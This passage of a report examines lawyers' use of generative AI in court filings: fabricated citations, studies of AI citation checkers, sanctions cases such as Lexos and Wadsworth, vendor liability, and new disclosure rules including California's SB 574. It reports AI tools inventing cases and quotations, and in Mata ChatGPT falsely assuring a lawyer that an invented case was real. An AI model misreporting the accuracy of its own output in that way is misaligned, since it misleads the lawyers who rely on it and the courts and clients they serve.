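Lawyers run into the same barrier. According to the court opinion posted by Law360, Feldman said he could not verify some citations because he had given up a database subscription over its cost. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla called his explanation "convoluted" and entered default judgment against his client. A lawyer who can't open a source can leave it out of the brief.

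#### Newer tests

Models can miss citation errors even when they have the cited text. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. When Verma swapped in an unrelated case, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models often accepted a page because it was on the right topic. Telling them to check the specific page helped but also produced more false alarms.

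If one of the 40 citations in a brief has the wrong page, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would have an 82% chance of catching it, based on Verma's figures, but would also flag five or six correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag only about two correct citations, but would have a 54% chance of catching the error. Some of the planted errors may not be real errors, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

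Models do better when given the whole opinion. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court, and the best was right 97% of the time. That model, Gemini 3 Flash, had also helped to build the test, which may have inflated its score. Overall, the models wrongly accepted 4.3% of claims that the opinion contradicted, but 15.4% of claims that it did not address. This is a serious weakness in a citation checker, because an invented detail is often absent from the source. However, there were only eight claims that all seven models got wrong, which suggests that a second checker could catch many of the first one's mistakes.

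Demir tried this on a related task, choosing which of several statements describes what a cited case decided. When none of the statements was right, language models still picked one 38% to 86% of the time. Accepting Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when a second, cheaper model agreed cut its wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but unnecessary human review rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

These studies did not test the most capable models available at the end of 2026, which may do better. But *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that such results describe particular tools and tasks at one point in time, and can't show how a tool will fail on the matter at hand. For now, it makes sense to run a checker before the manual check so that the lawyer can look hardest at what it flags, but the lawyer should still open the sources when it flags nothing.

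### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Seven checks per authority take time, and saving time is a large part of the case for using AI. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the checking often cancels out the saving. AI tools do not understand whether a statement is true, and users cannot see how the tools arrived at it. Lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of their work, so they must verify the output by hand, and the more they rely on AI, the more damaging an error can be. Yuvaraj expects a tool's net value, the time it saves minus the time spent checking, to often be negligible for research, drafting and document review.

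Yuvaraj (2025) makes clear in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* that this is a hypothesis. The paper concludes more boldly, in a passage Above the Law quotes, that AI's net value to legal practice is "grossly overestimated".

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, replies that checking is already part of a lawyer's job, since lawyers verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. It also says that Yuvaraj relies on dated studies, overestimates human accuracy and has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify. It adds that many litigators never read the cases they cite, so AI has exposed an existing bad habit.

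A reader replied in the comments that no data are needed, because the cases in a textbook are real, while a lawyer could spend a long time looking for an invented case before giving up.

Much of this dispute depends on what one compares AI with. Reading 40 cases at ten minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes, but a careful lawyer doing the research by hand would read them too, so AI doesn't add that time. The extra time goes to ruling out fakes, reading real cases that turn out not to fit, and rewriting the arguments that relied on either. At GPT-5.1's fabrication rate, a 40-citation brief would contain two or three fakes on average. If each took half an hour to rule out, that would add about 80 minutes, much less than it takes to draft a long brief. Misrepresented authorities could take far more time to deal with, because the lawyer may have to abandon a whole argument late in the work.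 Proper checking would be new work for lawyers who used to cite cases without reading them, but they already had a duty to do it before AI.

The experiments so far give some support to Yuvaraj's critics. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI tool for reviewing debt-collection cases in which a creditor seeks to win by default. The tool gave people highlights and citations to check against the documents, and those using it worked faster and more accurately. The same paper describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone saved no time.

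In both experiments, people already had the right documents, so they did not have to find out whether a source existed or whether the tool had missed a better one. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore more plausible for open-ended legal research than for reviewing a known set of papers. The summaries did not save time, which also suggests that a tool is more useful when it takes the lawyer straight to the passage that needs checking.

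## Signing and supervising: who answers when several people worked on a filing

Several lawyers often put their names on the same filing, and each may assume that another has checked it. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers signed two briefs that contained false quotations and misrepresented authorities, and one brief also cited an invented case. Sandeep Seth, one of the five, had used ChatGPT for the research. The other four did not know that, and nobody verified the citations. Judge Julie Robinson found that all five had breached Rule 11, but her fines ranged from nothing to $5,000.

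### The rules inside a team

Rule 11 applies to everyone who signs, and trusting a colleague, however experienced, does not satisfy it. Robinson pointed out that a lawyer who has not checked a filing can decline to sign it. Although she was acting without a request from the other side, she did not have to find bad faith, so she could fine the five for carelessness alone. New York's federal courts require bad faith when a judge acts without such a request, so a lawyer who honestly trusted a colleague would have a better defence there.

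The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.1 covers lawyers who manage a firm or supervise other lawyers, whether or not they sign anything. They must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers under them follow the conduct rules. Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for supervising staff who are not lawyers, such as the employee who ran CoCounsel in *Farris*. The association's Formal Opinion 512, which Robinson quotes, applies both rules to AI. Managers must set clear policies on its use, and supervisors must ensure that people are trained in the tools and their risks.

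A partner's supervisory duties require reasonable effort, so a partner can meet them even if a junior files an invented case. The partner is responsible for the junior's breach only if the partner ordered or approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. A partner who also signs the filing loses much of that protection, because courts applying Rule 11 assess the signer's own inquiry into the law. Juniors also have duties under Rule 5.2. A supervisor's instructions excuse them only if the supervisor reasonably resolved a debatable question of ethics, and whether to cite an invented case is not debatable.

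The firm shares responsibility under Rule 11 except in "exceptional circumstances", which the rule does not define, so judges have a lot of room.

### Comparing the tool with a junior lawyer

Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, argues that lawyers should review AI output as a good senior partner reviews a junior's draft. Courts reason similarly. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi quoted an earlier ruling that a lawyer's duty "cannot be outsourced to technology or delegated to co-counsel". The signer may use work from AI or co-counsel but has to answer for it.

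Comparing an AI tool to a junior lawyer helps establish who is responsible for a filing, but it is a poor guide to how much to check. A partner learns which juniors to trust, and someone who has cited cases accurately for three years will probably do so next week. A tool's record is weaker evidence, because the vendor can replace the model with one that fabricates more. A partner can also ask a junior where a case came from, but a tool may answer such questions falsely. In *Mata*, Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it wrongly answered that it was.

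A junior lawyer who invented a case would risk their career, so a partner can reasonably assume that the cases in a draft exist and look mainly for weak reasoning. A lawyer reviewing AI output has to check first that the cases exist. Many partners probably review a trusted associate's draft lightly, and the same review would not be enough for AI output.

### The person who used the tool

Courts have generally been hardest on the drafter. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025), a family sued Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes in federal district court in Wyoming over a fire. Rudwin Ayala of Morgan & Morgan, a large national firm, wrote motions to keep certain evidence from the jury. He uploaded his draft to the firm's in-house AI platform and typed requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine". Eight of the nine cases in the result did not exist. Judge Kelly Rankin fined him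 $3,000 and removed him from the case.

In *Lexos*, Seth went further with his prompts, telling ChatGPT to take "the role of a judge" and write an order denying the other side's motion, with supporting case law. The authorities it produced were unusually strong, which might have made him suspicious. His mother and aunt were dying at the time. Robinson sympathised, but said he could have asked for an extension or for help from one of his many co-counsel. She fined him $5,000, ended his permission to appear in the case, and told him to report himself to the disciplinary authorities in the states where he is licensed.

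Seth also asked her not to penalise the others, saying he alone was to blame, but she fined three of them. He promised never to use AI to find cases again. She thought this missed the point, since he had breached the rule by using a tool he did not understand and not checking the results. She ordered him to file a description of how his firm would check its citations in future.

In *Withers*, lawyers on both sides cited invented cases. Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing a Mississippi city over legal fees. His lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, drafted a brief with a program called First Drafts and cited two such cases. Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, used her firm's research software and cited four in two filings. In June 2026, Judge Aycock fined Wilson $2,500 and Williams $3,500, and barred both from her court for two years.

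Williams had breached her firm's policy, which required lawyers to verify the software's output, and Aycock counted this as evidence of bad faith. Williams had also known that the software was not designed to cover Mississippi law. She stressed that her legal claims were correct even though the cases were not. Aycock, quoting another judge, called such a coincidence a "stroke of pure luck" and gave her no credit for it.

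### Signers who did not read, and an associate who did

Kenneth Kula, a senior lawyer at Buether Joe & Counselors, had worked on a different brief in *Lexos*. He was on a family holiday abroad when his colleagues filed the two faulty briefs, and he had read neither. His firm banned AI, and he said he had no reason to think that Seth, who worked elsewhere, was using it. Robinson fined him $3,000, partly because he did not accept that he had done anything wrong.

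Reading the filing may help a signer, but it is not a reliable defence. Rankin wrote that *Wadsworth* might have been "a closer call" if Ayala's two co-signers had made some inquiry. The invented cases had no page references or full dates, so even a quick look might have revealed that they were fake. In *Lexos*, however, the Kansas lawyer David Cooper read both briefs in full, noticed nothing wrong with the citations, and still had to pay $1,000.

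Michael Doell, the most junior of the five, was in the hardest position. He had added exhibit numbers to Seth's draft and suggested small corrections. Nobody had asked him to check the law, and Seth had thirty years' experience. Robinson called his position "untenable" and gave him only the public admonishment that all five received, but she still found that he had breached Rule 11. To comply, an associate in Doell's place would have had to recheck a senior lawyer's research uninvited or refuse to sign, and few associates would find either easy.

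### Supervising partners and their firms

T. Michael Morgan, Ayala's supervisor in *Wadsworth*, had suggested excluding a term used in one plaintiff's testimony and then had no further involvement in the motions. Rankin called Morgan's reliance on Ayala's experience "understandable" but fined him $1,000.

In May 2026 Morgan asked to appear in *Wilder v. President & Fellows of Harvard College*, a Massachusetts suit over the alleged theft of body parts from cadavers donated to Harvard Medical School. Justice Kenneth Salinger of Suffolk County Superior Court refused, citing both the Wyoming case and Morgan's breach of state rules by filing the request himself. An associate had drafted the Wyoming motions, but Salinger held Morgan responsible because he had signed them, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer can't represent plaintiffs in morgue scandal because of past AI errors*. In June the plaintiffs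 asked the court to cancel the refusal and let them withdraw the request, but Salinger refused.

Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer in *Lexos* and the managing member of Buether Joe, had not looked at either brief. Robinson fined him $3,000 and ordered him to set up procedures for checking citations, because the firm's ban on AI, without training, enforcement or verification, did not reassure her. The ban may even have done harm, since it gave the firm's lawyers a reason to think there was nothing to check. It also did not bind outside co-counsel such as Seth.

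Morgan & Morgan itself escaped a penalty. It showed that it had trained staff not to use the platform as Ayala did, and after the show-cause order it made users acknowledge that they must verify the output. Rankin said he would probably have ordered something similar. Evidence of training and the new warning helped the firm, whereas a verification policy counted against Williams in *Withers*. Firms therefore have a reason to write a policy even if they do little to enforce it, because it can shift the blame to whichever lawyer breaks it. Users can also easily start clicking to accept a warning without thinking about it.

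In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (Kevins, 2026), a New York judge considered a brief that a lawyer admitted to practice in 2024 had copied largely from AI-generated text. The New York State Bar Association reports that the judge found both the supervising lawyer and the firm in breach of Rule 5.1. The supervisor had said that he did not know how to use AI, which the judge treated as a further failing. Each lawyer paid $1,000 towards the other side's costs, and the firm, which could have organised the checking, paid $8,000.

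*Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, another case the association describes, shows how little a policy may achieve. A new associate at a Mississippi firm used Grok, an AI chatbot, to draft at least ten filings that contained hallucinations. The firm then restricted its lawyers to one approved product, and it later emerged that she had broken that policy. The court disqualified her and two supervisors from the case and ordered the firm to audit itself and report back. An audit probably does more than another policy because somebody has to check the old filings. England's High Court likewise said in *Ayinde* (2025) that it expects managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

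### Local counsel

A lawyer who isn't licensed in a state can ask a court there for permission to appear in a single case, called admission *pro hac vice*. Many courts require that lawyer to work with local counsel, a locally licensed lawyer who also signs the filings. In Kansas, local counsel must "participate meaningfully" in the case. In northern Mississippi, they remain responsible to the client and for the conduct of the case. In practice, local counsel may receive a finished brief on the day it is due.

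Penalties for local counsel have varied widely. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached conduct rules over AI-generated authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them but not against local counsel. He said that he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

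The local lawyer in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon dispute over a family winery, fared much worse. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes the order requiring him to pay $14,205.66, or 15% of the other side's costs and legal fees. The lead lawyer, who had taken the case for free, had to pay the remaining 85% and another $15,500.

In a Pennsylvania case, local counsel signed and filed papers using his own electronic credentials, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026). The judge had him share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers, and the other lawyer paid $4,000 to a legal aid organisation (Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026)).

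| Case | What local counsel had done | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth*, Wyoming | Had not received the motions before filing | $1,000 |
| *Lexos*, Kansas | Read both briefs but checked no citations | $1,000 |
| *Withers*, plaintiff's side | Discussed drafts with the drafter but checked no citations | $1,000 and disqualification |
| *Withers*, city's side | Had not received the filings; had let co-counsel sign for him before | $1,000 and disqualification |
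| *Couvrette*, Oregon | Signed the lead lawyer's application to appear and attested that he understood local counsel's duties | $14,205.66; must attach the ruling to future applications |
| Pennsylvania, January 2026 | Signed and filed the papers | Had to share his firm's AI policy |
| Delaware | Received the brief at the last minute; took responsibility for it | No fine |

Cooper in Kansas also received his briefs late and also took responsibility. He had voluntarily stopped acting as local counsel for a year, but he still paid $1,000. Judges have wide discretion over penalties, and these results are hard to fit to a common scale. There is also little sign that partial effort lowers the fine, since Cooper, who read everything, paid the same as the Wyoming lawyer who had read nothing. The fines alone therefore give local lawyers little reason to read a brief if they don't also check its citations.

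Cooper's firm is drafting a policy requiring its lawyers to check every citation themselves when they act as local counsel. This would be a real second check, but it could add hours of work to a long brief, which either the client or the local lawyer would have to pay for. Lawyers who do not have to sign may respond to these rulings by leaving their names off filings, which would reduce the number of signatures without leading to more checking.

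The lawyers' mistakes in *Withers* also hurt their clients. Aycock had cancelled the March trial, and she removed the drafters and disqualified both local lawyers, which left both sides without representation. She gave them 60 days to find new lawyers. If Withers neither found one nor chose to represent himself by 7 August 2026, she would dismiss his case.

### When a false citation reaches a judge's order

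In many US courts, a judge who has decided a motion asks the winning side to draft the order, so an invented case can pass from a lawyer's brief into the court's ruling. This happened in Georgia after Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial.

Land (2026) reports that in *Payne v. State*, a Georgia Supreme Court decision, the prosecutor Deborah Leslie used AI software for her briefs opposing a request and for a proposed order refusing it. She did not check the citations. The trial judge issued an order containing at least nine citations that were invented or did not support the points they were cited for. Law & Crime reports that Leslie's proposed order ran to 37 pages and the judge's final version to 33, so someone probably edited it without looking up the cases.

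Asked about this at the hearing of Payne's appeal, Leslie said she did not believe the citations had been in her version. A justice replied that the same cases appeared in her earlier brief. The court barred her from practising before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of legal education. It also cancelled the order, told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side had drafted, and urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully.

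The justices disagreed about the head of the office. The majority admonished the district attorney's office, on whose behalf Leslie had filed the briefs. Justice LaGrua, joined by Justice Colvin, thought this went too far, because a district attorney has to be able to rely on staff who have sworn an oath, and this one had apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. But the office did not promise to expand its internet and social media policies to cover AI until March 2026, nearly three years after *Mata*, which makes it hard to argue that it had done enough beforehand.

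The trial judge signed last, and the Supreme Court imposed no personal penalty on the judge. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, and the court left any discipline to other bodies, including Georgia's Judicial Qualifications Commission. The judge was also best placed to protect Payne, whose appeal now has to wait for a new order.

### Whether the vendor answers for anything

A court can impose a Rule 11 penalty on a lawyer, a law firm or a party to the case, and an AI vendor is normally none of these. In *Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, the false citations came from Descrybe.AI, a legal research product, and the lawyer paid a $500 fine. In the Pennsylvania case, the judge called the source one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools" (Mealey's, *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites*, 2026), and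 again a lawyer paid. In *Wadsworth*, the law firm had launched the AI platform itself, so Judge Rankin could have sanctioned the firm as the provider, but he did not.

A lawyer could try to recover the money by suing the vendor, but the contract would be an immediate obstacle. In its consumer terms in late 2024, for example, OpenAI told users to check output for accuracy, offered the service without warranties, and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the user's payments over the previous year. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 under that cap, however large the fine. A big law firm may be able to negotiate better terms, but a lawyer practising alone probably can't.

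Disclaimers can protect a vendor even against people who never accepted its terms. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The judge reasoned in part that OpenAI had warned users ChatGPT could be wrong and that the journalist who received the false text had not believed it.

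A lawyer who sued an AI vendor over invented cases would face a similar difficulty, because the vendor would argue that the lawyer caused the loss by skipping a check that every lawyer must make. Sanctions rulings would support that argument, since judges such as Robinson have held that any reasonably competent lawyer should know that these tools invent cases.

Misleading advertising might give a lawyer a stronger claim against the vendor. Magesh and colleagues, who tested legal research tools, noted that LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. A lawyer who bought a product because of such a promise could argue that the vendor had discouraged checking. The vendor could answer that each link led to a real case and that it had not promised the tool would describe the case accurately.

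### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators can protect a technology much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex automated system fails, people blame the nearest human, who may have had little control over it, instead of the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they faced.

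Lawyers fit part of this description because they can't inspect the model or reduce its error rate, and the vendor, which can do both, pays nothing when a court fines them. But the pilots had minutes to understand what was happening, while Seth had more than a week between his first draft and the deadline. He could have looked up every case or asked for more time.

Another reply is that clients pay lawyers to bear this responsibility. In most courts, only licensed lawyers may represent other people, and a signature is valuable to a judge because the person vouching for the filing could lose their licence. Robinson relied on this when she wrote that local counsel give filings "a presumption of legitimacy". If lawyers could blame the software, they would be charging clients for an assurance they didn't have to honour.

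This reply is convincing for Seth and Joe, who chose how to do the work or how to run the firm, but weaker for Doell, who had little say in either. Within legal teams, though, blame has mostly not fallen on the last person in the chain. The drafters usually received the heaviest penalties, Doell and several local counsel were treated more leniently, and the trial judge in *Payne* received no penalty.

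Elish's argument therefore applies better to the division between lawyers and vendors. Making vendors share the cost need not relieve lawyers of their duty to check. Software is already good at catching non-existent cases, and a vendor could run that check once for all its users, before any lawyer saw the answer. At present, a vendor's main reason to do so is to attract and keep customers.

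## Telling courts and clients that AI was used

A lawyer who signs a filing already vouches for the law in it, but the lawyers in *Mata* and *Lexos* signed without checking that law. Some courts have started asking for a separate statement about AI. These disclosure rules vary a lot, so lawyers who work in several courts have to keep track of which one applies.

### Four kinds of rule

Some courts ask only whether the filer used AI. If a document prepared for a case contains AI-generated content, the Federal Court of Canada requires a declaration in the document's first paragraph. The court's notice, updated in May 2024, exempts dictation software and AI suggestions that a person considered and then worked in by hand. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), a lawyer did not declare that he had relied on an AI research tool and admitted it only after repeated directions from the court, which ordered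 him to pay costs personally. Judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, began requiring a disclaimer on motions prepared with AI after the false citations in Hannah Payne's case, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026).

A judge learns nothing about accuracy from a declaration like this, since someone who has checked nothing can truthfully make it. Other courts want filers to confirm that a person checked the output. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, posted such a rule in November 2026, to apply from the start of 2027. Lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). If they breach the rule, the court may strike the document, treat the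 affected issue as waived, or end the appeal. It may also fine them or make them pay some of the other side's legal fees. Because the client loses any argument that is waived, this penalty could fall hardest on someone who never saw the brief.

Connecticut's rule does not require a certificate. The state's judges decided in June 2026 that filers must independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that an AI tool produces, or risk a penalty that ends the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

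Since December 2024, Ontario has required every factum (a written legal argument) to include a signed statement that the signer is satisfied that each authority listed is authentic. The rule applies whether or not the lawyer used AI, so copying an invented case from an old brief breaches it just as taking one from ChatGPT does. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), a lawyer filed a factum that cited non-existent cases and lacked the statement, and the judge ordered her to show cause why he should not hold her in contempt.

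Some courts ban the use of AI to write certain documents. Practice Note SC Gen 23 of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, which took effect in February 2025, prohibits using generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit, witness statement or character reference. These documents should give a person's own knowledge in their own words, and an AI tool could overstate or understate what the witness remembers. Each document must state that AI did not generate its content. In an affidavit, the witness swears to that statement, so making it falsely means lying on oath.

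The rules also cover different errors. Ontario's statement would not have exposed Steven Howe's mistakes in *Farris*, because the sources he misquoted were real. The Tenth Circuit's certificate covers quotations, so Howe would have had to certify three quotations that did not exist. Neither requires the lawyer to certify that the cited case supports the argument.

### The rule the Fifth Circuit turned down

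Judge Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Texas, was already requiring a certificate of human checking in 2023, according to Texas Lawbook. In November of that year the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed something similar for every brief. On the draft form in its *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5TH CIR. R. 32.3*, a filer would tick a box to certify either that no generative AI had helped to draft the document or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis, for accuracy. The court could strike the document and penalise the signer for a material misrepresentation.

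Elrod later counted 13 comments on the proposal, although the index the Fifth Circuit (2024) published with them lists 17 commenters. Some commenters wanted a stricter rule. Gary Sasso, president of the law firm Carlton Fields, which bans generative AI from its legal work, called the proposal "almost worse than no policy at all". He argued that a lawyer could have ChatGPT write the brief and a first-year associate check that the cases existed, and nobody would have looked for better authorities or thought about the other side's argument. Alan Goldstein, a California lawyer, objected to the word "human" and wanted the review done by a lawyer or someone under a lawyer's direct supervision.

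Other commenters thought the rule unnecessary. Brian King, a New Orleans lawyer, pointed out that a lazy lawyer could already copy an unrelated brief from the internet, and nobody had needed a special rule for that. A separate article in Texas Lawbook warned of satellite litigation, or side disputes over whether someone had filled in the certificate properly. Judge Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, and Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, proposed deleting the reference to AI and requiring everyone to certify that all citations and legal analysis had been reviewed for accuracy.

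The Fifth Circuit adopted neither version. Its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminded lawyers that existing rules already require them to check their filings and warned that "I used AI" would be no excuse. The reminder cites Rule 6(b)(1)(B) of the federal appellate rules, which is about bankruptcy appeals. This is probably a typo for Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which Elrod cites.

Two years later, in the opinion sanctioning Heather Hersh over her brief in *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse. The rejected rule might not have stopped Hersh. She did not mention AI when the court first asked her to explain the false quotations, and someone willing to give a court an evasive answer could also sign a false certificate. But before filing, she would have had to state on the form whether she had used AI, and a false certificate would have been easier to prove than an evasive explanation.

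The Tenth Circuit faced the same objection. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted documents they had not checked, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). Both courts thought the existing rules already required lawyers to check their filings, but they disagreed about whether repeating the requirement would help.

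### What California's SB 574 requires

California put its rules in a statute, SB 574, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 574* reproduces the official text, Chapter 858 of the Statutes of 2026. The act sets no start date and has no urgency clause, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for a California law signed the year before. *New California Laws Taking Effect In 2027 Target AI, Social Media, ICE* (Maxwell, 2026) also includes the act.

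The bill began in 2025 as a housing measure. Senator Tom Umberg replaced its contents with rules on AI in January 2026, and the Assembly then amended it repeatedly (ComplexDiscovery, *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*). Commentary from the spring therefore describes an earlier version. Four provisions of the final text matter most to lawyers who rely on AI output.

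#### No delegation

Under California's SB 574, a lawyer may not "delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence", but the act defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law". Fraser, a lawyer at an international firm, traces the problem in *California SB 574* (2026) to a 1922 California case, which treated giving legal advice and preparing contracts as legal practice even when no court was involved. On that definition, a lawyer who had a tool write the first draft of a contract might break the law even after revising it carefully. Supervising the tool would be no defence, because the provision bans delegation outright. Fraser also doubts that the legislature can regulate this at all, because California's courts admit lawyers and set their conduct rules.

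Interpretations of the ban vary widely. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a news digest based on the governor's announcement, describes it as barring lawyers from handing core work "such as drafting briefs" to AI. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, reports that the law firm Holland & Knight thinks AI may still help with research and drafting if a lawyer remains responsible for the legal judgement. Another firm, Farella Braun + Martel, expects the ban to do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool (*SB 574 Advances*, 2026).

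The narrower reading fits the text better. The next paragraph of the act sets duties for any lawyer who uses generative AI "to assist in the practice of law", and those duties would rarely apply if most such assistance were illegal. The ban probably covers lawyers who pass on an answer or file a draft without using their own judgement, but nobody can be sure until a court or disciplinary body decides a case.

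#### Reasonable steps to verify

Lawyers who use generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output, including all case and statutory citations, and to correct errors in any material they use. This duty covers letters of advice and internal summaries as well as court filings. It is therefore about as broad as the one in the State Bar's abandoned first draft on competence, but because the steps need only be "reasonable", lawyers can check a deposition summary less closely than a citation.

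The same part of the act bars lawyers from entering confidential or personal information into a tool unless access to that information is limited to the lawyers themselves and people they have authorised who are bound to keep it confidential. An earlier version applied this rule to "public" AI tools. The final version drops that word, so a vendor's description of its product as private does not determine whether lawyers may enter such information.

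#### Disclosure to the court

The act requires lawyers to disclose the use of generative AI "for all documents submitted to the court". It does not specify how, so a footnote, a cover sheet or a standard sentence might be enough. Lawyers do not have to identify the tool they used or the part of the document they used it for. ComplexDiscovery points out that the act also does not define "the court", which leaves open whether a California lawyer appearing before a federal judge must comply.

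It is also unclear how much AI use triggers the duty. The act defines generative AI as a system that "can generate" new text, images or other content. A word processor with a built-in drafting assistant arguably fits that description, even if the lawyer used it only to correct spelling. The duty may or may not apply when a lawyer asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar area of law and then writes the whole brief unaided. The cautious course is to disclose any AI use, but this makes each disclosure less informative.

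An earlier version of the bill would also have required judges to disclose whether anyone involved in researching or drafting a ruling had relied on AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). The final act only directs the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to review its standard on judges' use of AI. A lawyer in Los Angeles will have to tell the court about AI in a brief, but the act doesn't require the court, which is testing an AI clerk, to disclose its own use.

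#### Citations that a lawyer has personally verified

The last provision applies whether or not anyone used AI. It amends section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, California's counterpart to Rule 11, to bar filings from containing citations that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". Holland & Knight notes that this includes citations supplied by an associate or paralegal, or taken from an old brief.

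"Verified" has no definition. The legislature dropped "read" from the earlier wording, "read and verified", in August, so a lawyer could now argue that finding the case in a database is enough. Holland & Knight thinks verification may mean confirming that the authority exists, is still good law and supports the point, which is hard to do without reading at least part of it.

The late change from "the attorney" to "an attorney" created another ambiguity. If a partner and an associate are both responsible for a brief, the clause could mean that only one of them must have checked every citation, or that both must have. The act omits clearer wording that legislators had agreed on in July, which would have required the filing lawyer to certify that they, or a lawyer under their supervision, had personally read every cited case.

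A court can sanction the lawyer, and normally the firm, for a breach. But unlike Rule 11, section 128.7 gives the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper even when the judge raised the problem, and doing so avoids a sanction under that section. The section therefore gives lawyers more reason to correct errors quickly than to check before filing. California judges can also use other powers to sanction lawyers. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), before the act passed, the state's Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief full of fabricated quotations.

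The section also exempts discovery, the stage at which each side demands documents and answers from the other. The personal verification rule would therefore not apply to a motion to force the other side to hand over its emails, even though such a motion can cite many cases. The duty to take reasonable steps would still apply if the lawyer had used AI.

ComplexDiscovery found an apparent drafting error in the act. California judges cannot fine a client for breaching "paragraph (2)" of the certification rule, which used to require that legal arguments have a proper basis. The act put the new citation rule in paragraph (2) and moved the old requirement elsewhere, but did not update the cross-reference. Taken literally, the act protects clients from fines over unverified citations and removes their protection from fines over a lawyer's baseless legal arguments.

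The duties on delegation, output and disclosure are in the separate statute that regulates the State Bar, and have no penalty of their own. The State Bar would presumably enforce them.

### Rules that depend on the document

Alongside its ban, the New South Wales practice note allows lawyers to draft written submissions with AI, but they must state in the submissions that they have verified that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant. They may not rely on a generative AI tool alone for that check, which is a sensible limit given how many errors the automated checkers missed in the tests by Liu and colleagues. An expert needs the court's permission before drafting any part of a report with AI.

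England and Wales may end up with a similar division. The Civil Justice Council, an official body that advises on civil procedure, consulted in early 2026 on AI in court documents. Its interim report proposed that legal arguments and statements of case should not need an AI declaration if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. Witness statements intended for trial would need a declaration that AI had not generated the content.

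This approach puts the declaration where the reader cannot check the content. A judge can look up a case cited in a legal argument, but no database shows whether a witness really remembers what an affidavit says.

| Jurisdiction | What the filer must state | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Court of Canada | That AI generated content in the document | Updated notice of May 2024 |
| Ontario | That every authority in a factum is authentic | Since December 2024 |
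| New South Wales | That AI did not generate the evidence; that citations in AI-assisted submissions are verified | Since February 2025 |
| Connecticut | Must verify AI-produced citations and evidence | Issued June 2026 |
| Tenth Circuit | That a human verified authorities and quotations | From 1 January 2027 |
| California | That the lawyer used generative AI | From 1 January 2027 |
| Fifth Circuit | Nothing about AI | Declined to adopt a rule in 2024 |
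| England and Wales | Proposed: that AI did not generate a trial witness statement | Consultation in 2026 |

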